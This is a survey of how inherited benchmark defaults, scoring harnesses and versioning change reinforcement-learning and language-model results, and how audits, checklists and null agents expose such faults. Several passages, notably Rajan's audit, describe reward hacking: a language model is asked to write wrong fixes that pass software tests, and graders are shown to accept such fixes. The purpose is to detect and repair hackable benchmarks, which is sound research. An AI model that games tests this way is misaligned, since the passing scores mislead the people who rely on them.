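| Little changes | Falls no longer end episodes in Gym's Hopper | SAC and ALM earn about as much |
| Little changes | New Meta-World rewards, MAML | No significant difference |
| Little changes | Life information, BTR on two of five Atari games | Scores almost the same |
| Little changes | Length weighting, training on right and wrong answers | Same conclusion |
| Ranking holds | Sticky actions, DQN and Rainbow | Scores usually fall, Rainbow stays ahead |
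| Ranking holds | Life information, BTR and PQN | BTR's lead grows from twofold to threefold |
| Ranking holds | 16 right answers required instead of one | Gaps between models grow, order nearly the same |
| Ranking changes | New Meta-World rewards, MOORE and Soft Modularization | A 17-point lead disappears |
| Ranking changes | Control Suite's Hopper instead of Gym's | MBPO and ALM fall from SAC's level or above to zero |
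| Ranking changes | Sticky actions, the Brute and DQN | The Brute loses its lead on two games |
| Ranking changes | Rainbow retrained under new Atari settings | Rainbow-IQN no longer looks worse than Rainbow |
| Ranking changes | World records instead of a human tester | MuZero and GDI-H³ swap places on the median |
| Ranking changes | MMLU harness | LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B swap places |
| Explanation changes | Untrained discriminator, imitation on Hopper | A third of the expert's score without demonstrations |
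| Explanation changes | Bootstrapping at the time limit in a maze | Large replay buffers do almost no harm |
| Explanation changes | Control Suite's Hopper instead of Gym's, DIAYN | Most of the discovered skills are poses |
| Explanation changes | Coin-toss rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Almost three-quarters of the gain remains |

Sticky actions and the new Meta-World rewards each appear in more than one group, so the outcome depends on both the default and the algorithms being compared.

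### Environment defaults, algorithm settings and chance

Two published scores can also differ because of the algorithm's own settings or the random seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested these influences separately in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, training four algorithms, mainly on Gym's Hopper and HalfCheetah, with five seeds per setting.

Algorithm settings and the choice of software both had large effects on scores. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one that other papers had used. With the same small network, three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

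Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, to measure the effect of chance. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. They also list the number of runs reported in seven earlier papers. Six reported five or fewer, and two of those six reported only their best runs. Some of the evidence about defaults, including the Rainbow re-evaluation, also relies on few runs.

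The ranking of the algorithms depended on the robot. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah to TRPO's 1,255, but on Hopper it scored 1,632 to TRPO's 2,965. Henderson and colleagues observed that DDPG had learned only to keep Hopper upright until the time limit, which earned the survival bonus. The two robots also have different bodies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

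Reward scale is harder to classify because it is part of the environment, but the sensitivity to it comes from the algorithm. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy, yet DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when that number was below 0.01.

### When the code explains the improvement

PPO appeared in 2017 as a simpler successor to TRPO, and researchers widely credited its higher scores to clipping, which is meant to limit how far each update moves the policy. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO with and without such changes, training at least 80 agents for each score.

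| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them, which gives PPO a lead of 470 points on Hopper. The lead is 47 points if both algorithms have extras and 99 if neither does. On Humanoid, TRPO with extras beats PPO. (The Humanoid scores say little about walking, since at 5 points per step a robot earns 1,030 by staying up for about 200 steps.)

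Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping but with a selection of extras. This version outscored the one with clipping and no extras on all three robots. The result is strong evidence that the accepted explanation for PPO's success was at least incomplete, but it is mostly about algorithm code rather than environments. The two overlap where the code rescales or clips rewards, because the agent then learns from different numbers than the benchmark reports.

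In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five Gym robots and varied over 50 settings, nearly all of them in the algorithm. Researchers rarely report how they set a policy network's starting weights, but shrinking those in the last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The discount factor also strongly affected performance. Repeating each action for two steps helped on two of the five robots.

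In the same study, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that bootstrapping at the time limit made no apparent difference, which they think is because the limit of 1,000 steps is long. But Reda and colleagues found a clear benefit on HalfCheetah and Ant with the same limit. They used TD3, which reuses old experience many times, whereas PPO and similar algorithms discard it after a few updates. Both results could be right if, as Pardo and colleagues argue, faulty targets do harm mainly by making stored experience go out of date.

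Switching software libraries can change both the environment and the algorithm. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three beat the human level in half their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. In a pilot study of DQN, they had found that Stable-Baselines3 and Dopamine fill in missing screen frames differently, one with copies and the other with blanks, which affects what the agent sees. The two libraries also start reducing the agent's random exploration at different times, which affects how it learns. When Hundal and colleagues repeated a published study with another implementation of DDPG, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

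### Scoring the same outputs twice

The effect of a scoring rule is easier to isolate because researchers can apply a new rule to saved outputs without running the model again. Any difference in scores then can't come from training or from chance in the model's answers. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) did this for six language-model benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Scoring choice | Largest change, in points | Effect |
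|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | Code that extracts and runs answers | 0.6 | Minor |
| GPQA, science questions | Code that extracts answers | 1.0 | Minor |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 | 274 of 5,064 answers disputed |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Missing answers count as failures or not at all | 2.3 | A lead shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 |
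| τ-bench, customer service | Check the final database or the actions taken | 16.9 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | Better than the median entrant, or a gold medal | 20.9 | Pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

Masters and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule matters more in complex tasks, where a harness needs rules for what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. The pattern is plausible, but six benchmarks are too few to establish it. They also included only benchmarks that already had at least two public scoring rules. The change on MLE-Bench is partly a matter of definition, since winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median.

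### How much papers disclose

No published survey appears to have counted how many papers in reinforcement learning or language model research relied on a given default. Anyone could make that count if papers stated their environment version, their rule for ending episodes and their scoring settings. Several narrower surveys give partial answers.

The closest study to this question is *SoK* by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), which reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Two reviewers read each paper. Only 27 of the papers (41%) fully specified the task. The reward was unclear in 10. In 18, the description of how the environment changes from step to step, which should include when an episode ends, was unclear. Only 21 papers reported all the algorithm settings, and 22 analysed the variation between training runs. The field has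 few standard environments, so researchers usually have to describe their own. A paper that uses the Hopper benchmark can name it and rely on Gym for the rest of the specification, so these figures may not apply to benchmark research.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on teams of agents that learn to cooperate. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Published scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the sample, varied widely on one map of a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. Differences in the environment's version and the length of training explained part of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. Unreported settings are a likely cause.

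*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of papers using language models for software engineering named the model, but only 16% gave its exact version. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined whether papers report the harness and the grader version, but it is a pilot study of twelve papers.

Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular software repositories rather than papers. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count, and others silently included them in the score. A paper that relied on this software could therefore omit these counts without its authors knowing.

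Saved data may not show a later reader which setup was used either. *Minari* (2026) notes that a file containing only recorded steps does not reveal whether the time limit was changed, a wrapper was missing or the simulator was a different version.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The ranking or the explanation changed in 10 of the 17 cases in the first table (59%). These cases are not a random sample, so the share of all published conclusions that depend on defaults could be different.

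Auditors usually investigate a benchmark because something about it looks wrong, so the problems they find may not be typical. Even a neutral reason for choosing papers can distort the result. Chandak and colleagues found understated starting scores in most of the seven papers they checked, but they had chosen papers that attracted a lot of attention on social media. Surprising claims attract attention, and a starting score that is too low makes a gain look more surprising.

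Some demonstrations are meant only to show that a conclusion can change. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which QMIX had beaten an older algorithm, VDN, across 14 StarCraft maps. When they picked six of the maps, two at each level of difficulty, QMIX's lead disappeared. This is a good reason to fix the set of maps in advance. But there are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and the result from one choice does not show how many of the others would give the same result.

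Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that time limits made no difference, but they reported this in a few lines of a much larger study, and it might never have been published on its own.

An invented example shows how strong these two biases can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers depend on a default. Auditors check 40 papers that look suspicious and find that 20 depend on one. If they publish 18 of the 20 positive findings but only 4 of the 20 negative ones, 82% of published audits will report dependence on a default, although the true rate is 5%.

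Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. They searched the 2023 papers of two large conferences for ones with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries, and added seven papers from elsewhere. The search was meant to confirm that researchers make this assumption, so the count is weak evidence of how common it is. A paper that makes the assumption may still reach a correct conclusion.

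It is also hard to decide what to count. If 300 papers use the same robot and its survival bonus distorts comparisons, this could be counted as one faulty default or as up to 300 affected papers. Because the papers share the robot, and often the baselines and code, they are not 300 independent pieces of evidence.

### What a fair estimate would need

To estimate fairly how often conclusions depended on defaults, researchers would start with a random sample from a defined group of papers, such as all papers with public benchmark results at certain conferences. Before running any experiments, they would write down each paper's main conclusion and decide how large a change would count as reversing it. They would first try to reproduce the result with the original settings, then change one default at a time, using enough random seeds to distinguish an effect from chance. If a paper includes an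 explanation of why its method works, they would add a control that lacks the supposed cause. They should also report the papers whose code no longer runs, because leaving them out could bias the estimate.

Castro used part of this design when he changed DQN's Atari settings one at a time. He found that the frame skip and the number of frames the agent sees at once had large effects. But he tested only one algorithm, so his results cannot show whether changing these settings would change how algorithms rank.

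The sample would have to be fairly large. If 20 of 100 unrelated papers changed their conclusions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 29%. Papers that share a benchmark contain less information. With $n$ papers in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes within a group, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

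independent papers. If the 100 papers came from five benchmarks with 20 papers each, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to the equivalent of about 34, and the interval would widen to roughly 10% to 36%. Drawing papers from many benchmarks would therefore help more than adding papers on Hopper.

Testing 100 papers would take 12,000 training runs if each paper's two algorithms were run with ten seeds under the original settings and under each of five changed defaults. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than twenty times as many agents, so a study of this size is feasible for simulated robots. Atari would take far more computing time, because a single run on one game has often taken days. Testing scoring rules for language models would take the least computing time if laboratories kept complete records of their runs, but Masters and colleagues report that most public releases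 of agent results contain only the final outputs.

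## Which versioning, documentation and auditing practices have helped

Researchers can check whether a published result depended on a default only if they know which version of the environment produced it. The MuJoCo robots have had version numbers since they appeared in Gym as version 0 in 2016.

### What a version number covers

Gym and Gymnasium environment names end in a version number, as in Hopper-v5. Towers and colleagues say that maintainers should raise this number whenever they change an environment's behaviour.

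The Farama Foundation has followed this rule even for options that users have to switch on. It raised Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, from version 2 to 3 after correcting two faults. The optional wind had not varied independently between episodes, and resets sometimes left part of the old world in place, which made the environment behave unpredictably. In April 2026 the foundation raised Taxi, a toy navigation problem, to version 4 because the rainy-weather option did not work as documented.

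The version number in an environment's name covers only the environment's own code. Upgrading the physics engine can also change the task, as when MuJoCo 2.0 set Ant-v2's contact forces to zero. The maintainers released versions 2 and 4 of the robot environments when they moved them to new simulator interfaces, but the name doesn't change when users upgrade the engine themselves.

Wrappers can change too. Gymnasium 1.3 corrected a wrapper that rescales rewards, which had behaved differently when running many copies of an environment at once. An agent that trains on Hopper-v5 through this wrapper may receive different rewards before and after the update. A user can also set the survival bonus to zero and still correctly call the environment Hopper-v5. To identify a task fully, a paper needs to give the environment's name and version number, the releases of the library and the physics engine,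 and every wrapper and changed argument.

Version numbers have helped when maintainers raised them after changing a benchmark and papers reported them. A reader who sees "Walker2d-v4" can look up that version and learn that the robot's feet had unequal friction. Meta-World's sets of tasks kept their names when the rewards changed, so readers could not tell from the name which rewards a paper had used.

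Language-model tests have a similar system. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends a new task version for a small change, such as removing a faulty prompt, and a new benchmark version for a large one. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source tool, numbers its task versions and prints the number beside each score. The number is only a label, so repeating an old test usually means installing an old release of the harness, whereas a Gym user can still select Hopper-v4 by name after version 5 has appeared. A task's version number also leaves out much of what a harness does, which can affect scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with the two harnesses.

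### Correcting a fault and keeping the old task

Gymnasium's maintainers usually release a corrected environment under a new version number and keep the old version for a time so that researchers can repeat earlier work. But the old code needs upkeep. Versions 2 and 3 of the MuJoCo robots relied on mujoco-py, an unmaintained link to the physics engine, which made it hard to support a new release of Python. In June 2025 the maintainers moved both versions to a separate package, which researchers can still install.

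EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, still uses old environment names but runs them on a newer engine. According to its *Mujoco (gym)* page, version 2 and 3 names are now aliases that run on MuJoCo 3.6.0. Someone who asks for Ant-v3 gets the historical 111 observation values from a newer simulator. EnvPool also still offers Pusher-v4, which Gymnasium does not allow on that engine. Reusing an old name is riskier than removing the environment, because the name still matches the earlier paper even if the task has changed.

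Keeping old behaviour available can also create faults. Gymnasium 1.0 changed the point at which a finished environment restarts when many copies run together. Some users needed the earlier behaviour, so version 1.1 restored it as an option. Gou and Lu (2026) found in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* that this option gave wrong episode statistics in Gymnasium 1.3. From each environment's second episode onward, the log left out the first reward and counted the episode as one step too short. Version 1.4 corrected the fault, which had produced no error message.

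Meta-World now lets users select either set of rewards. This kind of choice is the most useful for research because users can run the same algorithm with both sets, but it also doubles what the maintainers have to test.

### Reward Reports and BetterBench

A version number shows that something changed but not why a setting has its value. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers keep a document recording what a system optimises and update it as the system changes. The document's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, implementation, evaluation and maintenance plans.

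Several of its questions cover information that inherited defaults lack. Developers explain how they engineered the reward and, if it combines several terms, how they chose the scaling. They also list known cases of reward hacking and any implementation tricks that had a surprisingly strong effect, and they keep a changelog. In such a report, Ant's developers would have had to explain why its survival bonus is 1 when the four-legged robot it came from had a bonus of 0.05.

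Gilbert and colleagues designed the reports mainly for deployed systems. Their worked examples cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing agent MuZero, film recommendations and traffic control. The examples show that people can complete a report, but not that doing so improves a design or changes how readers interpret a result.

In BetterBench, an external assessment of AI benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and interviews. Each benchmark received 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. Sixteen of the benchmarks were for large general-purpose models, and the other eight included the Arcade Learning Environment.

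BetterBench found that 17 of the 24 AI benchmarks it assessed had no easy-to-run script for repeating their original results, and another four had a script for only part of them. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported uncertainty. MMLU, the subject of the 2023 leaderboard dispute, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Model developers still reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

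The criteria are useful but do not replace running the benchmark. One criterion is whether the developers report the score of random behaviour. Developers could meet it without noticing that an agent that never serves outscores random play in Atari Tennis. All criteria count equally, so adding a contact address can earn as many points as adding a replication script. The assessment describes the benchmarks at one date and does not measure whether their developers later improved them.

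### Reproducibility checklists

Conference checklists can reach more researchers than voluntary reports because conferences can ask every author for information. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2019 along with a policy that encouraged authors to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of the conference's reviewers. They looked at the code in 2,255 of the 5,298 cases where authors had provided it, and found it useful in 1,315. Authors' answers to the checklist were not always reliable. About 40% said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

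Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-research conferences adopted in 2020. Researchers reported algorithm settings and summary statistics more often after the conferences introduced it. They said they released their code for only 46% of submissions.

An increase in reporting after a conference introduces a checklist may have happened without the checklist. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the improvement began before the checklists. The table shows the yearly change in the share of papers that reported each item, in percentage points, before and after each conference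 introduced its checklist.

| Item | NeurIPS (2019) | AAAI (2021) | IJCAI (2021) | ICML (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 5.0 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 5.2 | 5.7 → 1.4 |
| Hardware | 0.8 → 11.7 | 1.1 → 1.9 | −0.3 → 1.2 | 1.6 → 7.4 |
| Software dependencies | 0.0 → 1.6 | −0.8 → −0.9 | −1.3 → 0.7 | 0.4 → −0.3 |
| Experimental settings | −0.8 → 3.1 | 3.2 → −1.4 | 2.0 → −0.7 | 0.0 → −0.8 |

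Hardware reporting rose faster than before at all four conferences, and the change at NeurIPS was large enough that the checklist plausibly had an effect. Code sharing continued at about its earlier pace at three of them. Readers would learn most about inherited defaults from software dependencies and experimental settings, but reporting of both improved only at NeurIPS. The ICML figures after 2023 cover only two years of papers, and authors may choose a conference partly based on its requirements.

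Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. That estimate relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data. Because the sample was so small, the true rate for such papers could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

Shared code carries over the original default settings, including any mistakes in them. A second laboratory that reruns the code with the same survival bonus will get the same ranking, and the result will count as reproduced. Pineau and colleagues list this copying of mistakes among the objections to code-sharing policies, but reply that available code still makes checking much easier.

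### An audit that one researcher can run

A researcher can test a benchmark before building on it. The tests that take the least compute use null agents, which need no training: one does nothing, one acts at random, and one replays actions recorded in an earlier episode. A hundred episodes of Hopper take at most 100,000 steps, a tenth of a one-million-step training run. It helps to record the average reward per step as well as the total, because its sign affects whether an agent scores higher by ending an episode early.

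The next tests require training. The researcher trains one agent with every reward replaced by a constant and another with every reward replaced by a random number, then scores both by the benchmark's usual rule. If either does well, it learned the task from something other than the reward. One possible source is the rule for ending episodes, and giving all episodes the same length removes it. In Gymnasium's Hopper, the setting `terminate_when_unhealthy=False` does this.

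During every run, the researcher logs each reward term separately and checks that the terms add up to the total, because logs can be wrong. According to the Farama Foundation, an entry for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead before version 5. The researcher then changes one default at a time and reruns the rival methods under the same settings.

| Test | Fault that it would have exposed |
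|---|---|
| Do nothing | Silence passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and never serving beats weak players at Atari Tennis |
| Act at random | Ant's effort penalty exceeds its survival bonus, so an early ending can pay |
| Replay recorded actions | Atari games without randomness reward memorising |
| Train on a constant reward | Imitation agents earn a third of the expert's score on Hopper without demonstrations |
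| Train on a random reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps almost three-quarters of its gain |
| Fix the episode length | Early endings tell imitation and preference learners what the goal is |
| Log each reward term | Humanoid's contact cost was always zero in version 4 |
| Change one default at a time | Time-limit handling caused most of the harm blamed on large replay buffers in a maze |
| Rerun the baselines | MOORE's 17-point lead came mostly from Meta-World's new rewards |

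Developers of training environments for language models have found null agents useful for the same reason. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model diagnoses faulty training jobs. On an early version, a program that only matched keywords scored a perfect 1.000 because the prompts leaked the answers. After the repair, the program scored 0.296 and the language model GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.676. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that in 2.5% of cases its grader applied the correct fix itself before running the tests, so an agent that changed nothing should have passed those tasks too.

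Some checks need no additional runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes auditing 147 training environments every one to three days. The auditors look for many attempts with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns that score. They also reconstruct the work behind the three best attempts in each environment and check what it does.

Auditors should run a known solution as well as the null agents, since a test that rejects correct work also gives a misleading score. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reran the reference solutions in nine environments that every tested agent had failed. All nine passed, so the tasks were at least possible.

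The full procedure takes six times as many training runs as the original experiment. Comparing two algorithms with ten seeds each takes 20 runs. Training the new method on a constant reward and on a random reward adds 20, fixing the episode length for both methods adds 20, and changing three defaults one at a time adds 60, for a total of 120. This is manageable for simulated robots. On an Atari game where each run takes three to six days, the extra 100 runs would occupy one processor for 300 to 600 days, so most researchers would have to stop after the null agents and one or two of the training controls.

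### Faults that learning curves miss

These tests assume that the learner receives the rewards and observations the environment sends. Gou and Lu examined what happens when this assumption fails. They trained PPO on Hopper and three other simulated tasks while changing observations, actions, rewards or episode endings in transit between the environment and the learner. Some runs had a single wrong value, some had 1% wrong, and others had every value of one kind wrong.

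A common way to check such code is to see whether the agent's score rises. Unless every value was wrong, this check caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final score with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero on Pendulum, where zero is the best possible total, the logged score was perfect even though the trained agents actually scored between −1,639 and −1,196.

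Gou and Lu then recorded every step on both sides and compared the two records. This step ledger detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it, and raised no false alarms. On Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time, and on Hopper it took about 150 megabytes per run.

Most of the faults did little harm to the trained agents. Of 728 faulty runs that had passed both checks on the scores, 723 produced agents within the normal range or better. The faults mainly damaged the record of the experiment, which could still create a false difference between two methods if only one had the fault. A ledger also cannot detect a badly chosen survival bonus, because both sides of the ledger record the same number.

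### Automated audits and their errors

Experts need a long time to apply a checklist by hand, as Zhu and colleagues did for ten agent benchmarks. Several groups have since used language models to do this work.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, a tool that compares a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and software set-up. In one case, it found that the instructions named one data file while the reference solution read another. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar tool to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. That tool reported major problems in 25.7% of tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

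*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tried both detecting and repairing tests that accept wrong fixes, mainly on tasks from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Rajan asked a language model to write wrong fixes that would pass the existing tests, then new tests that would reject those fixes. A second model judged whether the new tests worked, and Rajan ran the tests to check.

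| Audit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | 24 issues that experts had corrected | found 54.2% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models together | the same 24 issues | found 83.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, missed faults | 21 issues that maintainers had corrected | found 66.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, false alarms | manual review of 56 major findings | 73% fully right, 91% at least partly right |
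| Rajan, new tests | the known correct fix | 61.9% wrongly rejected it |
| Rajan, model as judge | 61 verdicts that a test blocks a wrong fix | 49% wrong |

With these error rates, automated audits are useful for listing possible problems for people to check. The five models that Tu and colleagues used cost under $15 for 50 tasks, but together they produced 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or matters of opinion. If 73% of the major problems that Wang and colleagues reported are real, the share of affected tasks falls from 25.7% to about 19%, before allowing for problems the tool missed. This estimate is rough because the reviewed findings came from only 12 of the benchmarks.

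An audit's result also depends on which model writes the wrong fixes. Of the 49 SWE-bench tasks Rajan audited, 22.4% accepted at least one wrong fix written by one model, while an average of 57.8% did when a stronger model wrote them. A benchmark that passes an audit this year may therefore fail the same audit next year with a stronger model.

Automated repair is much weaker than detection. The judging model marked seven tasks as repaired, but only one had been. Running each new test on the correct fix would have exposed most of the bad tests, and Rajan recommends relying on such checks wherever possible.

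Human repair is slower and also incomplete. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. In 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version, Rajan's automated attack still found wrong fixes that passed.

None of these three audits covered simulated robots or Atari games, and Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded robotics. The audits therefore did not test whether a language model would detect that Hopper rewards an agent for standing still.

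### Advice, defaults and error messages

In 2017, Machado and colleagues recommended using sticky actions and not ending training episodes when the agent loses a life. The Arcade Learning Environment made sticky actions a default, so anyone who keeps its settings uses them. Eight years later, libraries still had different defaults for whether a lost life ends a training episode, so researchers had to know about the second recommendation to benefit from it. Other differences between the two recommendations may also have affected their adoption.

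Error messages and interface changes reach even users who have never read the research behind them. The imitation library stops with an error when episodes vary in length. Gymnasium's separate signals for termination and truncation broke old code, so users had to edit it. Gymnasium also blocks Pusher-v4 from running on the new engine, which prevents a bad experiment instead of just warning against it.

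People can still avoid the check by staying on an old release or switching to a library without it, such as EnvPool for Pusher-v4. A changed interface also protects users only if incompatible code fails visibly. CleanRL specifies Gymnasium 0.29, which predates the changes in version 1.0. When Gou and Lu ran it with Gymnasium 1.3 instead, it logged no episodes and gave no error.

Somebody also has to write the checks, answer complaints and maintain the old versions. Volunteers do this work for Gymnasium, and its 1.0 release alone combined more than 200 sets of changes. They have little time to test how much each correction changes published scores.

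Every correction also means that new scores cannot be compared directly with old ones. Unless maintainers publish baselines for the new version, a laboratory that cannot afford to rerun rival methods has a good reason to keep using the faulty version.
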